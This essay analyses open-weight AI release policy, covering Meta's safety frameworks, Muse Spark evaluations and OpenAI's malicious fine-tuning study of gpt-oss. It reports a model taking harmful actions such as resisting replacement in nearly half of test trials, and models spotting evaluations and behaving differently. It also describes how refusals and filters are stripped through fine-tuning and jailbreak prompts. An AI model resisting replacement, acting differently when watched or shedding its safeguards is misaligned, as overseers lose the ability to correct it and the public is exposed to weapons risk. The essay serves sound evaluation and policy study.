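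The Astral Codex Ten post contains a good reply to the fear that open models will lead to an AI takeover. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the closed companies don't have a safe system that hobbyists could make unsafe. If those companies did solve the problem, their six-month lead would give them time to warn everyone and prepare. This reply is weaker against Hinton's example of a lone attacker with a virus, since six months would not be enough if a defence takes years.

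Hinton said on the One Decision podcast that the people with the most resources should build powerful, benevolent AIs to keep bad actors' AIs under control. His hope is close to that of Zuckerberg, who also expects the better-equipped side to win. But Hinton added that nobody knows how to make an AI benevolent, and until someone does, the defenders' more powerful AI could itself be dangerous.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who shared the stage with Hinton at Ai4, rejected the choice between open and closed as artificial. She pointed out that in nuclear physics, scientists publish their papers openly while governments control the uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't settle whether weights are more like the papers or the uranium. Hinton's remark about Radio Shack suggests that he would compare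 them to the uranium.

On a panel at Davos, Bengio warned about the safety of current systems and described his "scientist AI", which would learn to make honest predictions instead of imitating people. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* records that the panellists disagreed about open-source development. Bengio also signed the October letter. Neither the disagreement nor his signature shows whether his view of open weights has changed since his Senate testimony in 2023.

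### Ng's charge of self-interest

Ng told the Ai4 audience that leading AI companies were spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". He had also defended open models two years earlier, when he opposed SB 1047, but his accusation about his opponents' motives was now sharper. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar charge in 2025, when he said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it".

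The suspicion is reasonable, since free models take customers from companies that sell access to theirs. But by the time Ng spoke, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter against restrictions and Amodei had rejected a ban in writing. The warnings could also be true even if the companies profit from them. Hinton, who left Google partly to speak more freely about the risks, gives the same warnings and harshly criticizes the companies' wish to avoid regulation.

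Defenders of open weights have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. A commentator in Fortune (2026) did not believe the reasons Silicon Valley companies gave for opposing a ban on Chinese models.

### Lambert's campaign for American open models

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025, while at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. He argued that Chinese companies were taking the lead in open models and that the United States needed laboratories with enough computing power to win it back.

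He was still making the case in July 2026. In *Kimi K3*, published on Interconnects, he wrote that many people who shape the American discussion have "clear incentives to depress the perceived capabilities" of the best open models. He called these models the "economic Achilles heel" of the frontier companies and quoted Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but personally supports open models. Ball had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they tend to slow AI development.

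Ball's remark points to a serious economic objection. If customers switch to cheap open models, the closed companies will have less money to train the next generation, and the United States could lose ground at the frontier while gaining it in open models. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might see that as a benefit, but it counts against Lambert's case, which is about winning a race.

Amodei wrote that the added risk of open weights is the same whether the models come "from China or anywhere else", which suggests that a dangerous American model would be no safer to publish than a Chinese one. Lambert has a good argument that researchers and businesses should not have to rely on China for open models, but that argument does not settle whether anyone should publish the most dangerous ones.

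### Whether these voices represent the field

These statements come from well-known individuals and may not represent AI researchers as a whole. The October letter, with 400 signatures, reflects more people's views, but the signatories chose to sign, and their request was about containment, not whether companies should publish weights. A representative survey would have to ask a random sample of researchers about specific cases, because someone who is happy to see today's models released might object to releasing one that could help design a virus.

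Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist who works on language models, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that his fellow academics seem to be "cheering on the open side". He says this is because open models are "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He also takes the safety concerns seriously. He acknowledges that a hosted model's safeguards can fail, but compares releasing a model's weights to leaving a pistol on the table, and hosting the model to locking the pistol in a cabinet.

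## Meta's written rules for releasing models and how it applied them

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, almost six months before Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The document set conditions for withholding a model. It was Meta's first safety framework, the usual name for a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to limits on development or release. Meta rewrote the rules in April 2026, the month it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. By October, when it released an open-weight version, it was citing a framework with a third name.

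### The three levels of February 2025

Meta (2025) limited the framework to its most advanced models and to catastrophic harm from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons. For each kind of harm, it described threat scenarios, which are ways someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe. In one, an AI breaks into a company's well-defended network and steals its most valuable secrets without human help, for much less than the black-market price of the job. Meta sorted models into three levels by how much they would help with such a scenario.

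A model was at the critical level if it "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the setting where it planned to use the model. Meta would stop developing it. A model was at the high level if it gave an attacker "significant uplift", meaning a large improvement at key tasks, but did not make a whole scenario possible. Meta would not release it and would let only a core research team use it. A model that gave no significant uplift was at the moderate level, and Meta could release it.

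At both upper risk levels, Meta would look for safeguards and could release a model once they had lowered its risk to moderate, so "Do not release" applied only until then.

The phrase "uniquely enable" set a demanding test. Suppose an attacker could get past a difficult step by hiring a chemist, studying for two years or asking a model. The model makes the attack easier but doesn't uniquely enable it, because the attacker has other options. Meta reasoned that each scenario described an essential part of a route to catastrophe, so if a model didn't uniquely enable that part, the obstacle was still in place. This argument is good for obstacles that nobody can get past without AI, but weaker for those that a few experts can already get past, where the danger is that many more people will. Meta's rules could catch those cases only at the high level.

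Meta also considered only "net new" outcomes, those that nobody could already bring about at the same scale and cost "with existing tools and resources". This marginal-risk test had the weakness that NTIA had warned about in 2024. If existing tools included other companies' models, a harmful outcome could stop counting as "net new" once a rival released a model that enabled it.

Meta still planned to publish the weights of models that passed the framework's process, writing, "We intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem." It argued that outsiders could then assess the models, which would improve the science of measuring risk. So in February 2025 Meta already had a policy of releasing models openly with exceptions for dangerous ones, and that policy was more specific than Zuckerberg's July letter.

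### Objections to the vague thresholds

The framework only partly met Dwarkesh Patel's request for a concrete condition that would rule out an open release. It listed the harms, but it didn't give a test score at which uplift became significant. Senior managers at Meta would make the final judgement, so an outsider who knew the rules could not have predicted whether Meta would release a particular model.

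Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive numbers for uplift, so it would rely on experts, including some from outside the company where appropriate. It also left out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency with security.

Both reasons have some merit. A complete list of the steps in a weapons plot would help the people Meta was worried about. Meta's later experience supports the point about measurement. When it built its own tests of weapons-related skills for Muse Spark, experts disagreed about how to design the tasks, how to mark the answers and what score would indicate real help to an attacker.

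But uncertainty about the right number is a weak reason for having no number. A speed limit of 30 is no more scientific than one of 28, yet everyone can tell whether a driver has broken it. A cautious, provisional threshold would have let outsiders check Meta's decisions. This mattered because the managers who judged the risk worked for a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Meta published some numbers in the next version of its rules.

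### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adopted on 7 April 2026, replaced the earlier rules. Meta described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in a post published the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework kept three levels but changed the tests for reaching them and the names of the consequences.

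| Level | Test in 2026 | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
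| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, but it must be "an essential controlling factor" to uniquely enable it. The switch to substantial contribution tightens the rule at the critical level, because a model can now reach that level by being one important help among several. The change is smaller at the high level, where the 2025 test was already significant uplift. Meta's change log presents the new phrase as replacing "uniquely enable" at both levels, which makes the tightening look larger than it was.

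The new names for the consequences, especially the change from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations", look like a bigger retreat than they are in practice, because both versions let Meta continue once it has reduced the risk far enough. Still, the new version allows Meta to keep developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

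Meta also fixed the "net new" test. An outcome now counts as new if people could not bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", even if a rival's model already makes it possible. SB 1047, which Meta had opposed, contained a similar rule. But Meta kept the old comparison in its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have the new model with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". In such a study, a model slightly better than its rivals would show little uplift even if all of them were dangerous.

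Meta added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI. Its scenarios include a model that behaves differently in tests than in real use, and one that evades or disables the systems monitoring it. Meta thought this danger was about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, so keeping the weights private would not remove it. Meta expected cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks to come mainly from people misusing models it had made available, whether hosted or open.

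Meta tests hosted models against people who can only send requests and try to get round the refusals with clever prompts. The most important addition for open weights is that, before an open release, Meta also has to consider people who can change the model through further training. Meta promised to train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable a hostile user could make it. OpenAI had recommended this kind of test to NTIA in 2024, so the two companies' written positions had become more alike on this point.

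The new version also gives example thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, the model is at the moderate level. If the rate is higher in any category, Meta treats the model as high-risk and holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. Carrying out a complete attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off any alarms, for example, would confirm the high rating.

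In biology, a model above the moderate level must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test set from the biosecurity group SecureBio. The minimum falls to 40% when testers disguise the requests with standard tricks. These figures are lenient, since even the 80% standard allows unsafe answers to one dangerous request in five. Meta calls the figures illustrative, but outsiders can compare them with published results.

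The 2026 version no longer includes the sentence about intending to continue releasing models openly. Meta still lists sharing weights as one way to be transparent, but only when its process allows it. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide which level a model has reached and whether to deploy it.

### An illustration: the same model, hosted and open

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not Meta's. A company has a model that could give useful help with making a chemical weapon. Its rule is that users may get answers to no more than 1% of dangerous requests. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, and it refuses 98% of them. The company also runs a separate program on its servers, a filter that reads the model's answers and blocks 90% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the model answers 20 and the filter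 blocks 18 of those answers, so 2 get through, or 0.2%. The hosted service therefore meets the rule. The company can also close the accounts of people who keep trying.

Now the company considers publishing the weights. The filter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. All 20 answers then reach the user, a rate of 2%, which is twice the limit. If the user also fine-tunes the model to stop refusing, the number of answers rises towards 1,000. More refusal training would not help, because the user could remove that too. The open release could pass only if the model gave little useful help even after hostile fine-tuning, perhaps because the company had kept the relevant chemistry out of its training data.

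### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model that Meta assessed under the 2026 rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The high rating was precautionary, because Meta had not shown that Muse Spark would enable an attack but could not rule out that it would substantially contribute to one.

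One reason was the model's scientific knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the expert baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's earlier open-weight models, scored 26.1%. Because Maverick was much weaker in this field, Meta's earlier openness is a poor guide to what it would have done with a model like Muse Spark.

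Knowledge of virology helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers, so Meta and the firm Faculty also wrote 44 tasks based on the obstacles that usually stop a chemical or biological attack. They tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and used a special prompt to overcome its remaining refusals. Meta counted a task as at least "possibly enabling" if the model's answers averaged half the available points or more.

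Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 on planning and carrying out an attack. (Meta gives the biological result as 53% in one sentence, but its chart and table show 50%.) A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta had not given the model internet access or other tools, and expected it to do significantly better with them.

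Meta ran the same tasks on three open-weight models, which it did not name. The best of them reached the mark on 8 of the 15 chemical tasks, 9 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 operational ones. It nearly matched Muse Spark, and anyone could already download it. The comparison is rough because there were few tasks and because the same open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own.

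If the comparison is even approximately right, whether Muse Spark's weights looked safe to publish depends on whether risk is measured as marginal or absolute. Judged by what they added to existing open models, the weights might have looked fairly safe. But the 2026 rules did not let Meta discount a risk because an equally capable open model existed, and Meta rated Muse Spark as high-risk. This is the clearest sign that the change to the "net new" test mattered.

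The safeguards worked well on the tests Meta chose. Meta AI, the company's assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98% of the BioTIER requests, while the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1 refused 21.2% and 13.3%. It also refused more than 92% of requests disguised with each of five standard methods, all fixed in advance. In a more general test of forbidden requests, however, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without its outside filters. The attacker succeeded 31.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% against GPT-5.4.

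Meta also monitored users for persistent attempts at misuse, and it kept some of its safeguards secret so that attackers could not plan around them. It could not have monitored people who ran the weights on their own computers. Meta wrote that it had not tested malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help skilled groups develop new biological weapons, since that was less relevant to a model available only through Meta's own assistant. Both decisions made sense for a hosted product. Because of them, the report does not directly measure how dangerous an open release would have been, though it supports Meta's decision to host the model.

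Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4% of the puzzles in Cybench, a common hacking test, compared with a reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also failed all ten multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

The loss-of-control risk was also moderate or lower, but Muse Spark came close to Meta's example threshold on one test. It took harmful actions in 47.7% of trials of Agentic Misalignment, which tests for behaviour such as resisting replacement, and the threshold was 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta published the threshold in the same month that it launched the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the figure before seeing the score.

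Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. Meta followed up and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. The finding gives little reason to doubt the high chemical and biological rating, because a model that hid its abilities would have scored too low, but it gives more reason to doubt the reassuring results on behaviour.

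Meta later assessed a version of the model that has several AI agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* placed this version at the same risk levels.

### Wang's explanation

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, said Meta kept Muse Spark closed because of safety. In an interview with Bloomberg Tech, he said the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", and he singled out "bio risk". telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reported him as saying that tests had found risks Meta could not safely contain in an open release. He added that rival companies were seeing the same problem as their models grew.

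Wang's account fits the biological findings in Meta's report. His statement that "a number of risks were elevated" fits less well, because Meta rated only chemical and biological risk as high. Both can be right, since he was describing early training and the ratings apply to the finished model.

Wang is one of the two people who decide a model's risk level under the 2026 rules, so he was in a position to know. He also had a commercial role. Zuckerberg had hired him from Scale AI, which Wang co-founded, to make Meta more competitive with OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. The safety findings gave Meta a real reason to withhold the weights, but they can't show whether it would have released them if the tests had gone better.

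Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay makes this harder to judge, because he explained the gap in open releases without mentioning the biological findings. Each man may have been right about part of the decision. But if biological risk was the main obstacle, Meta needed to explain how it had overcome that risk.

### Clearing Muse Spark Open

Meta released the open-weight version on 15 October 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company acknowledged that open weights raise their own safety considerations. It had therefore given the model additional safety training, and it reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and found that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

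Meta did not explain in the announcement how this framework differed from the April rules or what the thresholds were, so the April rules may not show what Muse Spark Open had to pass. Under those rules, releasing the weights of a model as capable as Muse Spark would have required Meta to reassess the risks, because it had promised to update its safety report whenever a hosted model became an open one.

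The extra safety training helps against casual misuse, since most people will run the model without modifying it, but it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. In the same announcement, Meta encouraged developers to train the model further and recommended software for doing so. An attacker could use similar methods to remove the refusals, so the refusals matter less than how much the model could help an attacker without them.

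Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, found that even a fine-tuned copy gave an attacker little help, or changed its thresholds. The announcement does not show which of these explains the move from a high rating in April to clearance in October, or whether Meta tested hostile fine-tuning. Meta referred readers to the model card, a document published with the weights, for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

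Meta had published long reports on its hosted models, including the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, so there was some reason to trust the promise. A short wait was also not unusual. Meta had announced the first Muse Spark report on 8 April, and the published version is dated 28 April. A delay matters more with open weights, though, because Meta cannot withdraw them if readers of the report find a mistake.

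## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a worst-case test of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released on 5 August 2025, fourteen months before Meta released Muse Spark Open. Meta's announcement did not mention a test of this kind. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss as a hostile user might, to see how dangerous it could become. They found that the altered model added little to what other open-weight models could already do, and the evidence for this is fairly good. They also found that it was still below the level at which OpenAI's rules call for strong safeguards, but this is less certain because they measured it against a hosted model that was itself close to that level.

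### The model and the question

gpt-oss comes in two sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion weights for the larger model and 21 billion for the smaller one. The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, about as much as a good laptop has. Both work only with text. OpenAI published them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification, and added a usage policy. The larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, on core reasoning tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

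OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and filtered hazardous material, especially on biology, out of its training data. Developers of other open models had estimated the risk of a release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this measures only the released version, while an attacker can retrain the model before using it. Wallace and Watkins work at OpenAI, and they instead used a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to estimate how capable a well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They applied it to a nearly finished version of the larger model but not to the smaller one.

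The test followed OpenAI's own advice to NTIA in 2024, which the company quoted in the model card.

### The High threshold

What the test had to show depended on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The version of 15 April, which applied to gpt-oss, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability in one of these areas if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The next level, Critical, is for models that could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

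In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what novices could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's chatbot from 2024 isn't part of the baseline. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

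OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its criteria for choosing these areas drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Both companies looked for "net new" harms, but OpenAI specified that the comparison was with a world without frontier AI. Meta added a similar phrase to its rules a year later. So their written rules were already becoming more alike in April 2025, months before Zuckerberg's superintelligence letter and the release of gpt-oss.

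A High rating would have come close to ruling out an open release, because publishing the weights would defeat all three safeguards against misuse that OpenAI lists: refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring of users, and restricting access to trusted people.

However, it is hard to say exactly where the threshold lies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the definition for biology does not make clear whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached High. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior management. METR (2025), an organisation that reviewed the test's methods, noted that OpenAI has not published the exact scores, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

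### An attacker with millions of dollars

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialised data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is sensible because anyone who could would gain little from the release.

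This attacker is far more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, but a well-funded group could alter the model and share the result with novices who couldn't have altered it themselves.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at many tasks are scored and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its score on a test of graduate-level science questions stayed about the same. This was expected because people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

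OpenAI's researchers then tried to make the model more skilled. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it further training on specialist material. For cybersecurity, they had it solve hacking puzzles. They used OpenAI's own training software, which an outside attacker is unlikely to have, so in this respect the test was more severe than most real attacks would be. They described the methods only in outline and did not release the altered models.

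### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main benchmarks in biology and compared the model's scores with those of human experts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things that people learn by practice or from colleagues | 80% | Below |
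| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in procedures that are not available online | 36.4% | Below |

The released model scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer, but the altered model beat the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Many people with much less than a million dollars can remove refusals, so an attacker could get a good part of the benefit without paying for the specialist training.

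Whether the models beat experts on the Tacit Knowledge test depends on the baseline. No model reached the 80% baseline, which is the score experts would get by pooling their answers and taking the most popular one for each question. But according to the model card, an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model OpenAI tested did better.

The best evidence that gpt-oss was still limited is that it scored below experts on the two tests of laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at this skill. Researchers made ProtocolQA harder by replacing its multiple-choice answers with short written ones, and 19 scientists with doctorates set the human baseline. For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, experts wrote down procedures they had used themselves and introduced the kind of errors that happen in the lab, such as a badly prepared tissue sample. Twelve scientists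 took the test, and the 36.4% baseline is their 80th-percentile score.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with o3, the strongest hosted reasoning model that OpenAI had rated below High, using a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three benchmarks. In the model card, which reports on a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge too.

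The altered gpt-oss was usually the strongest of the open-weight models, but rarely by much. It was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1, on ProtocolQA. On the Gryphon questions, its score did not differ significantly from those of Kimi K2, R1-0528 or Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It clearly led the competing open models only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unaltered gpt-oss was also ahead of them. When the researchers ran the released model without web browsing, as they had run its rivals, another open model matched or came close to its score on most of the benchmarks.

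SecureBio, a biosecurity group, helped OpenAI run four more tests, which covered work with particular pathogens, general molecular biology, practical virology, and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to include.

OpenAI summarised SecureBio's work differently in the model card, writing that gpt-oss "remained below" o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both accounts may be right, because SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. But the paper's summary mentions only that gpt-oss underperformed o3, not that the two were about equal on the outside tests.

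OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss could learn about biology by roughly halving several biology-related datasets in its training material. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, after training both models not to refuse. The two did about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have been weaker in biology if the cut had worked, but it was not.

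The comparison is crude because the two models may differ in other ways, and half of a large collection can still contain most of its facts. Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing the data made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding it back. They were less confident about the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, and thought further training on those might make the model more capable. Later experiments by other researchers removed dangerous material more thoroughly.

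### Results in cybersecurity

The hacking puzzles were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from high-school competitions, college competitions and an unsorted group, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They let the model search the web but blocked sites that had published solutions.

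After the training, scores on the professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on all the cybersecurity tests, although the specially trained version trailed o3 by only three percentage points on the professional challenges, according to the model card.

The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to explore, find several weaknesses and use them in the right order. None of the models, including o3, completed any of these attacks without hints. According to the model card, they failed even with hints, while the paper implies that hints led to some successes. Four of the five networks were easy, and Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional could break into all of them.

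In biology, the model had gained from losing its refusals and from searching the web. Neither helped with the hacking tasks, because the original gpt-oss never refused them and, 74% of the time, the trained version didn't try to browse. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, and giving up on promising ideas too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks that involve using tools and commands, so a few hundred puzzles were unlikely to fix these problems.

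A real attacker can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional set. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 10%, that chance would pass 75% after 14 attempts. But one model's attempts are not independent, because it often repeats the same mistake on a puzzle. The researchers therefore replaced *k* with *k*<sup>α</sup>, where α reflects how closely the attempts are related, and fitted the curve to their results. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge.

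The researchers called this estimate naive, and it extrapolates well beyond the number of attempts they made. How reassuring it is depends on the target. Hundreds of failed break-ins would probably alert the owner of a live network, but someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software can try in private as many times as their computing budget allows.

### Whether "below o3" justified release

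OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. The group reasoned partly that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was itself below High. This left a comfortable margin in cybersecurity at the time, but not in biology.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 system card for o3 that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach High. On 17 July, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help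 a novice cause severe harm and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI soon did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5.

OpenAI could rate ChatGPT agent High as a precaution and still launch it with added safeguards, but the same caution about gpt-oss might have stopped the release. That doesn't prove that OpenAI judged gpt-oss too leniently, since ChatGPT agent was more capable. But a model that cannot be recalled would seem to warrant at least as much caution, and a score near o3's left only a small margin for error.

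gpt-oss is not necessarily less dangerous than o3 just because it is less capable. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from the hosted model by getting around its refusals. Some attackers could probably get a lot, but they would have to use OpenAI's servers, where the company might notice and close their accounts.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, did not think the tests ruled out High capability. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a post about the biological and chemical tests, he guessed that there was a 25% chance that gpt-oss would turn out, in retrospect, to have met the threshold, and a 35% chance for o3. He estimated that the release would cause an average of perhaps 2,000 bioterrorism deaths across possible futures, which is compatible with a large chance of no attack at all. He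 still tentatively supported the release because he thought it would prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, and he expected it to help safety research.

Greenblatt's figures are personal guesses, and one reader replied that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones. Greenblatt's main point, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that the results were good evidence that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models, but weaker evidence about how dangerous all of these models were.

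OpenAI emphasized the comparison with other open models more than it had for earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues said this was because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after releasing weights. That explanation is a little odd, since a permanent mistake seems like a reason to worry more about the total danger, not only about the danger the release adds.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They used special prompts to get past the refusals of Kimi K2, Qwen3 and R1 where necessary, but did not connect these models to the browsing tool. As a rough guide to what browsing might add, they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a product apparently built on R1. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found that removing the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models substantially increased their measured dangerous capabilities,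 with larger increases in larger models. The rival models would probably also have scored higher if the researchers had fine-tuned them and let them browse.

This unfairness helps OpenAI's argument about marginal risk, because if the rival models were more dangerous than they looked, gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had. But it also means that the absolute risk from open models already in circulation was higher than the test suggested.

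A harder problem is that most of the biology questions were benign. They tested skills that a weapon maker would need but that ordinary scientists use every day, and nobody tried to make anything. A high score may therefore overstate the danger. Another reader of Greenblatt's post, who had worked in a laboratory, observed that much of the skill is manual, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. Scores could also understate the danger if a model helps novices in ways that exam questions don't capture. Experiments in which novices do real laboratory work would be more informative, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions plans for some, using harmless tasks. The case for releasing gpt-oss did not include results from any.

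Wallace and colleagues left AI self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because they argued that gpt-oss was far from High capability in it and that a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI did test the released model on programming and research tasks, where it did no better than o3 and o4-mini, so the omission was reasonable in 2025. It would be harder to defend for a stronger model, because the main safeguard OpenAI's framework requires at High capability in self-improvement is tight security, which would be pointless once the weights were published.

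"Worst-case" in the paper's title is also too strong. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model. Wallace and colleagues listed several things that might have raised the scores, including more varied training data, better software around the model, and several models working together. Their attack was strong by the standards of mid-2025, but anyone who kept the weights can try a better one later.

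In the original summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but did not claim that their scores settled it. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, they wrote that the results had led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The later wording is closer to what the experiment measured, and it concerns only marginal risk.

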